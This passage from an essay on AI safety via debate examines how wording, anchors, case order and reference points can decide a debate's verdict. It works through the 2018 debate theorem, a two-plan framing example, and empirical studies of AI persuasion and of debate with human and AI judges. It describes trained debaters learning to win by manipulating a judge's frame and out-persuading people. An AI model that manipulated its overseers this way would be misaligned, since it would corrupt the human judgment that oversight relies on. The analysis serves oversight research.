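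This is still speculative. The participants in these experiments came up with their own reasons, whereas a judge reads someone else's and can reread them. All three papers also share an author, Eric Johnson, so the theory needs more support from independent groups. Some experiments on AI debate have also found an advantage for the second speaker, which interference alone would not predict.

### The order of cases

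People often argue about moral questions by comparing cases, and the order of the cases also affects their judgments. The best-known example pairs the trolley problem's switch with a version in which the only way to save the five workmen is to push someone into the trolley's path. People who judge the push first tend to think it is wrong and are then more likely to rate hitting the switch as equally bad, while those who judge the switch first are more likely to rate it as more acceptable than the push.

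In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants judged trolley cases and cases about harmful omissions and moral luck (whether a bad outcome makes a careless act worse). The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other two groups. The researchers then asked about general principles, such as whether it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. The order of the earlier cases substantially influenced which principles the philosophers endorsed. A philosopher might therefore sincerely defend a verdict by appealing to a principle when the order of the cases had affected both.

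Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment tested the effects of order as well as wording. These effects were no smaller after a forced delay or among participants who claimed expertise or a stable opinion.

As with anchors, people seem to keep later answers in line with earlier ones. The order of cases does not make moral judgments arbitrary, though, since it mostly affects how people judge the switch, and starting with the switch does little to make the push seem acceptable. But Demaree-Cotton estimates that roughly 20% of people would change their answer, and they could decide the result on a question that already divides judges. This is one reason to run a debate twice with the speakers in opposite orders.

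### Choice blindness

Researchers might try to identify a judge's real preferences by asking the judge to explain them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested how reliable such explanations are. They gave 160 people a paper survey of moral statements, some about general principles and some about issues then in the news. One statement was about whether governments should be able to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. Participants marked how much they agreed with each statement, turned the page, and later went back to discuss their answers.

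The survey used a trick to reverse two of the statements after participants had responded to them. When participants turned the page, a strip of paper carrying the two statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off, revealing versions with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed with forbidding a form of surveillance now appeared to have agreed with permitting it. The survey found that 69% of participants missed at least one of the two changes. When giving reasons for the positions they had apparently taken, 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement.

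Some of these people may have assumed that they had misread the statement the first time, and defended the answer in front of them to avoid looking foolish. If so, their views would have returned to normal after the conversation. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, with two experiments on 140 and 232 people. They secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to political questions, and participants corrected only about half of the changes. When the participants rated the same issues again a week later, their views had moved toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for them. Requiring debate judges to write down their reasons for a verdict could therefore strengthen a preference that they did not have before the debate.

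## How a debater could win by choosing the frame

Wording, reference points, anchors and the order of reasons all change what people choose, and in a debate the debaters supply most of them. Training rewards a debater for winning, so it favors any of these that move the judge toward that debater's side. The possible damage depends on what the debate game computes, which Irving and colleagues worked out in 2018 for an idealized judge.

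### What the 2018 theorem guarantees

Suppose a computer program, H, replaces the human judge. H reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements, and outputs 1 if Alice has won and 0 if Bob has. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, but the debaters are not limited in this way. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what a computer can feasibly do.

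If only Alice speaks, she wins when there is some statement that makes H output 1. If Bob can reply, she needs a statement that still wins after every possible reply. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", each extra statement adds a symbol to the formula:

| Statements | Alice can win if | Problems that debate can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P: solvable in polynomial time |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP: a solution is checkable in polynomial time, as with a sudoku |
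| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P: one level above NP |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE: solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

The last row is the paper's theorem. For any problem in PSPACE, designers can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in the debate solves the problem. The proof relies on the standard textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating formula like the one in that row. The designers use the test at the end of the formula as the judge, and have Alice choose the ∃ values and Bob the ∀ values. Alice can then force a win exactly when the formula is true.

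Irving and colleagues illustrated this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and the judge has time to test only one number. Alice also states how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks it. Alice splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Bob cannot beat a true total, so Alice does best by telling the truth at the start.

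This debate ends with a check whose result does not depend on how anyone describes the number, whereas a debate about a value question ends with the judge, H, deciding what matters more. The theorem lets designers build H to suit the problem, but they cannot do so here because H is the person whose values the debate is meant to serve. Optimal play produces the answer that this person's verdicts support. If H favors one plan under one description and the rival plan under another, the answer can depend on how the debaters choose to describe the plans. The theorem is still true in that case, but it does not show that the answer is a good one.

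Later versions of the theory have the same feature. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), each debater's payoff is its probability of winning, and the debater with the correct answer can always expect a higher payoff, even with limited computing time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes such models as a long procedure M that consults a human H. Debate lets people skip most of M's steps, but they must still assume that M would give safe answers if someone ran it in full with H.

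Irving and colleagues offered their complexity arguments only as analogies, since they did not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also treats the step from the theorem to human supervision as tempting but too quick, and argues that research should focus on what models can learn. Both cautions concern the debaters' abilities, but dependence on the frame would remain a problem even if the debaters were perfect.

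### True statements with nothing to refute

The central claim behind debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This gives little protection against a frame, because a frame need not contain a lie. For example, if one plan for a town would produce half as much clean air as another, a debater can truthfully call the difference a loss, and the opponent has no false statement to expose.

Irving and colleagues considered statements that mislead without being false, and suggested telling judges to punish misleading behavior when the other player reveals it. This works well when a statement misleads by leaving out a fact. If Bob praises Bali's beaches and doesn't mention that they are closed, Alice can say so. But to show that a reference point is misleading, she would need to show that some other reference point is the right one, and the facts may not settle that.

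*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that honest debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) had already analyzed the choice of which claims to present. In its model, a world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing features and never lie. The judge updates correctly on each feature but doesn't account for the debater having selected it to win.

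Suppose a traveler wants to know whether a resort meets all 20 of their requirements, and a resort has an even chance of meeting each one. This resort meets them all, but each debater has only ten turns. The honest debater uses its turns to confirm ten requirements, while the opponent brings up irrelevant facts. The judge then puts the chance that the resort meets the other ten at 1 in 1,024 and wrongly sides with the opponent, even though neither debater has said anything false.

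A longer debate would solve this problem. Kovařík and Carey proved that if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal everything that matters. A longer debate does not solve framing in the same way. The students who read the disease problem had every number they needed to see that the two versions were the same, and the wording still changed their choices.

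Liu and colleagues told their debaters to keep to the facts of each detective story, but manipulative rhetoric still shifted verdicts. Some of that rhetoric consisted of logical fallacies, which an opponent could in principle have exposed. A debater's choice of reference point is harder to attack because the argument that uses it may contain no faulty step.

A debater can learn to choose a favorable frame without a theory of framing or any intention to manipulate. Suppose it sometimes describes its plan as the status quo during training. If it wins more often when it does, training makes that description more common. Both sides can learn this habit, since a single model usually plays both.

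Knowing the judge well would help a debater choose a frame. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described an informal debate in which the judge misunderstood the question. The honest debater never realized this, which made their case harder to argue. Irving concluded that debaters should probably know more about what the judge is thinking, but accepted that this might also show them ways to attack the judge. He doubted that hiding the information was a good solution, because a method that is safe only when debaters know little may fail with very capable debaters.

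### Two plans and two reference points

A small example shows how a frame can decide a debate in which everyone agrees on the facts. A town is choosing between two plans, and both debaters accept these scores:

| Plan | Clean air | Household budgets |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 |
| Q | 5 | 10 |

The judge is a resident who adds up the gains and losses from switching plans. Because of loss aversion, the resident counts each loss 2.25 times. (The example leaves out the curvature of the value function, which it does not need.)

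Each debater makes a true statement that invites the judge to start from that debater's option and consider a switch to the other. P's debater points out that Q would give up half of the clean air that P provides. Q's debater points out that P would take six of the ten points that Q gives to household budgets.

| Reference point | Switch | Clean air | Household budgets | Total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
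| P | To Q | −5 × 2.25 = −11.25 | +6 | −5.25 | P |
| Q | To P | +5 | −6 × 2.25 = −13.5 | −8.5 | Q |

Switching looks bad in either direction, so the judge prefers whichever plan is the reference point. Irving and colleagues worried that debate might handle some questions badly because it follows one line of argument while the answer depends on several considerations. They thought debate would handle such questions perfectly if the considerations combined by a simple operation such as addition. In this example the considerations are added, but the verdict still reverses when the reference point changes, because the numbers being added depend on it.

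Choosing Q because it has 15 points against P's 14 means treating a loss as no more important than an equal gain, which is itself a value judgment. Residents who have lived with P for years, and chose their homes because of the air, might reasonably reject that judgment. They could therefore prefer P without being tricked. The case that Q is simply the better plan is stronger if the town has neither plan yet, since nobody would then lose anything they had.

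A judge who has heard both debaters may give some weight to each view. If *w* is the share of the weight on P as the reference point, P's lead over Q is:

5.25*w* − 8.5(1 − *w*) = 13.75*w* − 8.5

This is positive only when *w* is greater than 0.618, so P's debater needs about 62% of the weight. With the average estimate of loss aversion from the 2021 meta-analysis, 1.955, P's debater would need 64%. If losses counted less than 1.2 times as much as gains, Q would win from either starting point, so the choice of frame would not matter.

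The winner therefore depends on how the judge combines the two descriptions. If each debater makes one statement, three simple judges would decide as follows:

| What the judge does | P's debater speaks first | Q's debater speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first reference point | P wins | Q wins |
| Adopts the latest reference point | Q wins | P wins |
| Gives both equal weight | Q wins | Q wins |

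All three judges accept the same scores and have the same degree of loss aversion. With either of the first two judges and a random speaking order, P and Q each win half the time, so training gives a debater no reason to prefer one answer. A user who sees only the debater's opening answer would get whichever plan the training run settled on. Kovařík and Carey found a similar result in their model: when the speaking order affects the judge's final belief, every answer between the two possible final beliefs is optimal.

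### Noise, rival verdicts and missing preferences

A judge might pick P one day and Q another for several reasons, and the value of a debate depends on which reason applies.

**A stable preference hidden by noise.** One resident prefers Q but is often distracted and picks it only 70% of the time, whatever the reference point. A majority of 11 independent judgments would favor Q about 92% of the time. Debate recovers the resident's own preference here, and more judgments or clearer arguments make the result more reliable. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes this kind of error as noise, which a procedure can overcome if it samples the judge often enough.

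**Several stable verdicts.** Another resident picks P 90% of the time when starting from P and Q 90% of the time when starting from Q, and would do the same next month. The verdict after a debate therefore depends on which starting point prevailed. Repeating the question from that starting point would not reveal this, because the majority of 11 judgments would agree with the same verdict more than 99.9% of the time. The result would look very reliable, even though the other starting point would have produced the opposite verdict just as reliably.

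A newcomer to the town has never thought about how clean air compares with household budgets. If the debate leads the newcomer to form a preference, the verdict reflects one that the debate helped to create. If the newcomer forms none, the verdict is close to random. Unlike with the resident who has two stable verdicts, nobody could have predicted the result by asking beforehand.

The AI Security Institute's post suggests assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, without knowing which ones. A commenter asked how anyone could check this for questions that have no independent answer. If the judge has two stable verdicts on a question, it is unclear which one should count as the error, and that would have to be settled before checking. The post also notes that a judge who rarely errs on everyday questions could err often in debates, because trained debaters might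 steer toward unusual questions on which the judge does badly.

Kovařík and Carey also need a standard of truth to measure a debate's error. For a debate about where to eat, they suggest measuring how dissatisfied the diner would be with each restaurant. This can work even for a diner who had no preference beforehand. It works less well for the town's plans, because residents' later satisfaction would depend partly on which plan they had become used to.

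Researchers can try to tell the cases apart before a debate begins. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose tests for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train the model on the results. One test is to repeat a question in a later session, and another is to ask it in different but equivalent words. Someone with a genuine preference should pass both. Someone with no preference tends to fail the first, and someone who constructs a preference from the wording tends to fail the second. The resident with two stable verdicts would pass the first if the wording stayed the same, so researchers need both tests.

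Ghafouri and colleagues allow that an inconsistent answer can still be useful. A person who picks one option in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, and training on that preference can be defensible. They would not accept this if the choices simply followed the wording or the order of the options. In practice, when they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The raters were judging content, not debates, so the figure does not show how often debate verdicts would change.

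Testing judges only after a debate would be less informative, because a newcomer who had just formed a preference might pass the test as if they had always held it. Similarly, the false answers in the choice-blindness experiments still influenced people's views a week later.

### Checking whether the judge's opinion settles

The 2018 paper contains two safeguards that could help with these problems. One is to ask for the judge's opinion after different statements in the debate. Irving and colleagues wrote that further argument should no longer be convincing by the end.

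Suppose that P's debater speaks first in the town's debate and the two sides alternate, each repeating its own reference point. The three judges would give these opinions after each statement, if the last one gives equal weight to every statement so far:

| What the judge does | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first reference point | P | P | P | P | P | P |
| Adopts the latest reference point | P | Q | P | Q | P | Q |
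| Averages over all statements so far | P | Q | P | Q | Q | Q |

The check correctly flags the judge who adopts the latest reference point. It does not flag the judge who keeps the first one, although that judge would have chosen Q throughout if Q's debater had spoken first. The judge who averages would have chosen P if the debate had stopped after three statements, but chooses Q from the fourth statement onward because P's share of the weight never again exceeds 62%.

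An unsettled opinion does not prove that framing is the cause, either. Kovařík and Carey describe a factual question on which a judge keeps switching sides until the end. The question is whether the number of features present is odd or even, and the judge expects nearly all of them to be absent. Each newly revealed feature reverses the judge's answer, and each time the judge feels confident that no more will appear. This question has a correct answer, and the debate only needs more turns to reach it.

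Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order as a different check. If this greatly changes the debaters' payoffs, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The check would expose the judge who keeps the first reference point. In their model the last speaker has the advantage, but they note that anchoring and framing could favor the first speaker in realistic debates.

Asking judges for their opinions during the debate may also change those opinions. A judge who has to state a preference after the first statement might stick to it to be consistent, as people may have done with their first prices in the anchoring experiments. The debate would then appear to have settled. Researchers could avoid this by showing different judges the same debate up to different points and asking each judge only once.

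### Arguing that the options cannot be compared

The other safeguard is that a debater can win by admitting ignorance, unless the opponent names an advantage that the judge does not see as offset. Alice admits ignorance when she argues that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare.

In the town's debate, suppose Alice says the plans cannot be compared and Bob defends Q. Bob points to Q's six extra points for household budgets, and Alice replies with P's five extra points for clean air. If the judge has no idea how to weigh the two, Alice wins. This is the right result for the newcomer, who has no preference yet.

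But Bob can first persuade the judge to treat Q as the reference point. The six points then become a loss worth 13.5, against a gain of only 5. If Bob were defending P, he could use P as the reference point and set a loss of 11.25 against a gain of 6. Either frame makes the options seem easy to compare, but the rule depends on the judge finding them hard to compare. The rule is therefore least reliable for a judge with two stable verdicts, who feels sure of the answer from either starting point.

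Alice can make a better argument by asking the judge to consider the choice once from P and once from Q, and to notice that the answer changes. The judge can check this directly, unlike a claim about clean air. A debater who expects to lose with either plan has a reason to make this argument if the judge is instructed to treat it as a justified admission of ignorance.

If such arguments succeed too easily, however, debate stops being useful, because almost every value question involves some trade-off. Irving and colleagues recognized this danger and thought designers could detect it only in part. Designers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance all the time, but they might miss a debater giving a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance, if the opponent could not win by pointing this out.

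A successful admission of ignorance also leaves the town without a decision. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that when a question turns on a disagreement between people, an AI system could choose an action that is reasonable either way, or leave the matter for further human deliberation. It describes inaction as a usually safe fallback, though not always the best choice. For the town, inaction means keeping the current plan. If that plan is P, P's debater gets the same result as if they had persuaded the judge to treat the status quo as the reference point.

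## Whether an opponent cancels the frame

The main reply to worries about framing is that a debate has two sides. If P's debater presents less clean air as a loss, Q's debater can present tighter household budgets as a loss, and a judge who hears both might return to their original view. The reply has some force, because in most framing experiments each person sees only one version of the problem. Political scientists began testing it in the early 2000s, since voters usually hear from more than one campaign.

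### Experiments with competing frames

Political frames mostly work by emphasis. A politician who calls a rally a free-speech issue draws attention to one consideration among several, whereas "saved" and "die" are two ways of describing the same numbers.

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault studied frames of this kind in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). They asked survey respondents whether a hate group should be free to hold a rally. When the question stressed free speech, 85% were in favor, compared with 45% when it stressed public safety. Other respondents heard both frames. A companion experiment did the same for government spending on the poor, with one frame about giving people a chance to get ahead and another about higher taxes. People who heard a single frame tended to follow it, even when it went against their general political values. Those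 who heard both mostly took the side that fitted their values.

This is better than simple averaging, which would have left support for the rally at about 65% whatever people's values were. Hearing both sides seems to have helped people work out which side fit their values. But they needed general values relevant to the question, and a resident may have firm views about free speech without having any about how much clean air is worth to a household.

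James Druckman's 2001 study removed the framing effect by stating both the lives saved and the deaths. His *Political Preference Formation* (2004) tested competing frames. Participants answered four problems, including the disease problem. Some read one wording and answered alone, while others also read the opposite wording or discussed the problem in a group first. The framing effect was large among people who read one wording and answered alone. It mostly disappeared among those who read both wordings and in groups that mixed people who had read different versions. Much of it remained in groups where everyone had read the same version.

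Druckman's problems favor cancellation. A person who reads that 200 people will be saved and then that 400 will die can see that both sentences describe the same program, so the second wording corrects the first. In a debate between free speech and public safety, the two sides raise different considerations, and both still matter after each side has spoken. The judge has to weigh them, as in most debates on value questions.

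### Frames of unequal strength

Dennis Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, asked what happens when one side has a better frame. They first had people rate how effective various arguments were, and used the ratings to choose strong and weak frames for each side. Their main experiment concerned a proposal to limit urban growth:

| Side | Strong frame | Weak frame |
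|---|---|---|
| For the limits | They preserve open space | They build a sense of community |
| Against the limits | They make housing more expensive | Voters lack the knowledge to decide such matters |

Participants in 17 conditions read different combinations of these frames, or none. A strong frame beat a weak one even when people read the weak one twice and the strong one once. When both sides had strong frames, opinions ended up between the two sides. In some conditions, the weak frame moved people away from the side it was meant to help. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing without removing it.

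This partly helps debate, because a debater can't win just by repeating a weak point. The drawback is that an opponent with only weak points can't cancel a strong one.

Chong and Druckman explained a frame's strength in three steps. A person has to understand the consideration the frame appeals to, it has to come to mind, and the person has to judge that it applies to the question. People are more likely to make this last judgment deliberately when they hear competing frames, because the contrast prompts them to compare. If strength depended only on careful judgments of relevance, debate would be working as intended when the stronger frame won.

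The experiment cannot show that it does. The ratings measured how effective people found the arguments, and an argument can seem effective because it is relevant or because it is appealing. Chong and Druckman themselves warned against confusing strong frames with better arguments. They noted that a strong frame can rest on exaggeration or lies that exploit fear, and can work through symbols and endorsements while giving little information about the policy.

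An opponent can expose a lie. But suppose P's debater describes one child in the town who has asthma, and Q's debater replies that the plan would cost every household $30 a month. Both statements are true and relevant. The judge may give the child more weight because one child is easier to picture than thousands of small bills, or because the judge thinks a child's breathing matters more than anyone's $30, and the verdict would be the same in both cases.

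### Frames heard weeks apart

All of these participants heard the rival frames close together. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated them by days or weeks in two experiments, one on the Patriot Act, a US counterterrorism law, and one on urban growth. Competing messages that arrived together again neutralized each other. When time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

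People who evaluated each message as they read it were an exception. They formed an opinion early, kept it, and gave more weight to what they read first. So a judge who keeps a running score during a debate may be less open to the second speaker than one who waits until the end.

A debate usually takes place in one sitting, which makes opposing frames more likely to cancel. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* offers some evidence of this in AI systems. In its 2025 experiments, neutral, Republican and Democratic language-model agents discussed political topics in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the attitudes they expressed leaned right in the early rounds if the Republican spoke first and left if the Democrat did, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. Equal turns in one sitting don't always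 remove the effect of order, though. In Liu and colleagues' debates, judges sided with the debater using manipulative rhetoric 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

A frame's effect can also fade after the verdict. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with an AI system remained a month later. If one debater's frame prevails, an immediate verdict records the judge's preference when the frame influences it most. Training would then reward the debater for a preference that the judge might largely lose within weeks.

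### How persuasive AI systems are

The political experiments used short texts written by researchers, and AI debaters would be much more persuasive than those. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss one of ten UK policy proposals by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. They measured how much people's agreement changed on a 100-point scale, compared with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics. Ordinary people shifted their partners by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and AI systems by about 13.9 on average. Of those who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system.

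The AI systems were more persuasive mainly because they made more factual claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People could barely tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims.

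This appears to conflict with Chong and Druckman's finding that a strong frame beats a weak one heard twice. But repeating one weak argument is different from making many separate claims, some of which may suit the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also had no opponent to challenge the claims. An opponent could expose many of the inaccurate ones, but would have less room to present its own frame.

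Other evidence suggests that people persuaded by AI are responding at least partly to reasons. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments by Lin and colleagues with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which chatbots were less than half as persuasive when they could not use facts and evidence. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared the effects of discussing policy proposals with six AI models to the results of deliberative polls, which measure how people's views change after balanced information and group discussion. The models tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls. This is encouraging evidence about what persuades people on policy, although the models were discussing the proposals rather than competing to win.

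Results on moral questions are less reassuring. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on a moral dilemma influenced people's judgments even without an argument. In a debate, each side makes a recommendation, so these effects might cancel. But the finding still casts doubt on the idea that people accept moral advice because they have weighed the reasons. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), an AI system argued against people's answers to the trolley problem's switch and push cases. Older adults tended to change their judgments more than younger ones, so the same pair of arguments might cancel for one judge and not for another.

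Studies of conversations may also overstate how persuasive a debater could be, because a judge typically reads a transcript instead of talking with the debater. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. However, Argyle et al. (2025) found no clear advantage over a generic message for either interactive messages or messages customized to the reader. A debater might therefore gain little from adapting its frame to each judge.

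The AI's instructions also matter. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that people rated AI advisors as more convincing than human ones, but that neither kind of advice changed how much they donated. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed an AI system to raise money for Save the Children, people gave 21 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than the comparison group. A debater trained to win is more like the fundraiser than the advisor.

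### When two sides argue

All of these experiments on human attitudes gave each person one AI partner at a time. For example, AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes how Lin and colleagues had chatbots for rival candidates talk to different voters. Each chatbot could move people in its own direction, so the two effects could cancel if one person heard both, but the experiments do not show that this happens.

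*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) comes closer, because some participants argued for their own side while an AI system argued for the other. These participants softened their views and ended up less polarized than people who wrote an essay without an AI partner (*d* = 0.43). Hearing both sides can therefore move people away from a prior opinion, even one they are defending. It is unclear whether the softening was an improvement, because the participants may have found merits in the other position, or the AI system may simply have argued better than they did.

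Experiments with AI systems on both sides have mostly used AI audiences too. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), rival campaigns run by AI agents tried to influence a network of other AI agents. On one topic, the campaigns moved attitudes by about 0.05 on the study's scale in opposite directions when run alone, and canceled almost exactly when run together. On genetically modified food, the campaign in favor had a brief effect and the campaign against had a lasting one, but attitudes barely changed when both ran at once. On another topic, both campaigns made the audience more accepting, so their effects could not cancel. AI agents may respond to frames differently from people, but the results suggest that cancellation depends on the topic even when the campaigners are alike.

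Cancellation can also result from poor judgment. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which gave AI judges competing legal arguments, suggests that a judge who cannot evaluate arguments may find both sides equally convincing, and so be harder to move than a better judge who recognizes the stronger case. If a judge's opinion is unchanged after a debate on the town's plans, the judge may have understood neither frame rather than weighed two good ones.

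### What self-play can equalize

It would be reasonable to expect frames to cancel if the debaters had equal skill and equal airtime, their frames were equally strong, and the judge had a prior value to return to.

Self-play helps most with differences in skill, because copies of one model argue both sides, but a model may not argue every position equally well. Lin and colleagues gave their chatbots identical instructions, yet the accuracy of the chatbots' claims varied with the side they argued. Training a model to win debates should narrow such gaps, since a model that argues one side badly loses debates it could have won.

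How much each debater can say depends on the rules. A word limit stops a debater from winning by length, as the critic did in Kenton and colleagues' early runs, but it doesn't guarantee that both sides make the same number of claims. One side may have a long list of statistics while the other relies on a single principle that takes a paragraph to explain.

The strength of the frames depends on the question and the judge, so self-play cannot equalize it. In fact, greater skill on both sides could make the difference matter more. Suppose that a judge leans toward P by *a* before the debate, that the best frames for P and Q have strengths *p* and *q*, and that both debaters have skill *k*, which multiplies the effect of their frames. If the judge adds everything up, the lean toward P after the debate is:

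*a* + *k*(*p* − *q*)

Let *a* be 1, *p* be 2 and *q* be 2.5. With a skill of 1, the lean is 0.5 and P wins. With a skill of 3, roughly the ratio between the AI systems and the ordinary people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the lean is −0.5 and Q wins. The debaters are evenly matched both times, but the more skilled pair overturns the judge's prior preference. This improves the verdict if Q's frame is stronger because it points to something the judge would care about more on reflection, but makes it worse if the frame is stronger only because it is more vivid.

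Real judges may not add frames up in this way. Judges who compare the frames and dismiss the weaker one would give the stronger side an even larger advantage, while those who grow suspicious of skilled persuasion would give it a smaller one. Suspicion may be a weak defense against AI debaters, since Stanford (2025) reported experiments in which people were more receptive to opposing arguments from AI than from another person.

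Self-play does not supply a prior value. For the newcomer who has never compared clean air with household budgets, *a* is zero, so any difference in strength between the frames decides the verdict, however small the difference and however skilled the debaters. If the frames are equally strong, they cancel, and the newcomer still has no reason to prefer either plan. Even a judge who gives both frames equal weight may not end up neutral. In the two-plan example, the loss-averse resident chose Q when both reference points counted equally.

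## What experiments on AI debate have measured

AI debate experiments with human judges have produced moderately encouraging results on questions with a known answer. These results are harder to apply to value questions, because researchers can see that a judge changed sides but cannot check whether the change was an improvement.

### Human judges on factual questions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct half the time.

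| Judges | Debate: accuracy before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and skeptical judges, so it also helped people whose general views did not already match the evidence. Its lead over consultancy was large among mainstream judges, partly because consultancy made them less accurate. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. Among skeptical judges, debate led by only 4.7 points, which was not a significant difference. Still, having an opponent clearly limited the damage a misleading argument could do.

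The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, with 507 participants, covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

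The debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. About half of the judges held a false general belief about their topic, which made low initial accuracy more likely. Accuracy would have risen toward 50% even if some judges had merely lost confidence in their first answer and guessed, so the final figure is a modest success.

Carro and colleagues found that accuracy after a debate was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and after researching online they became more confident even in the wrong answers. A preliminary experiment in the same paper, with 192 other participants, tested a very short form of debate with one argument for each answer.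 Participants who read the arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the AI model alone.

The 2026 Carro study also tested juries. With judges' answers combined by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when groups talked after reading a debate.

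Voting works well when judges make different mistakes. If a frame pushes most judges toward the same plan, it will push the majority vote the same way. Weighting votes by confidence could strengthen this effect on a value question, because a judge with two stable verdicts is confident in whichever one the frame produces.

In panels of seven AI judges that were all copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). Discussion helped in panels that mixed models and assigned personalities, where judges in the minority abandoned 11.1% of correct answers and 27.8% of wrong ones. Requiring three copies of one model to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

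Single AI judges gave mixed results as well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, which reached 78.5% accuracy, higher than the human judges.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps judges most when it gives them information they lack, and less when they have to revise an existing belief. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar result on code and logic tasks, where debate helped a weak AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

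Debate can offer less of this kind of help on value questions. A debater may know far more than a resident about what dirty air does to the lungs, and can pass that knowledge on through debate. But the debater has no comparable expertise in how much the resident should care about that harm.

### Manipulative rhetoric in detective debates

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether presentation can sway a human judge who also hears an opponent. Each of their 369 judges read a debate of six speeches about one of four detective stories, and then chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. The researchers left the opening speeches alone and rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four ways. Every device seemed to help the side that used it:

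| Device | Change to the speeches | Shift toward that side, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
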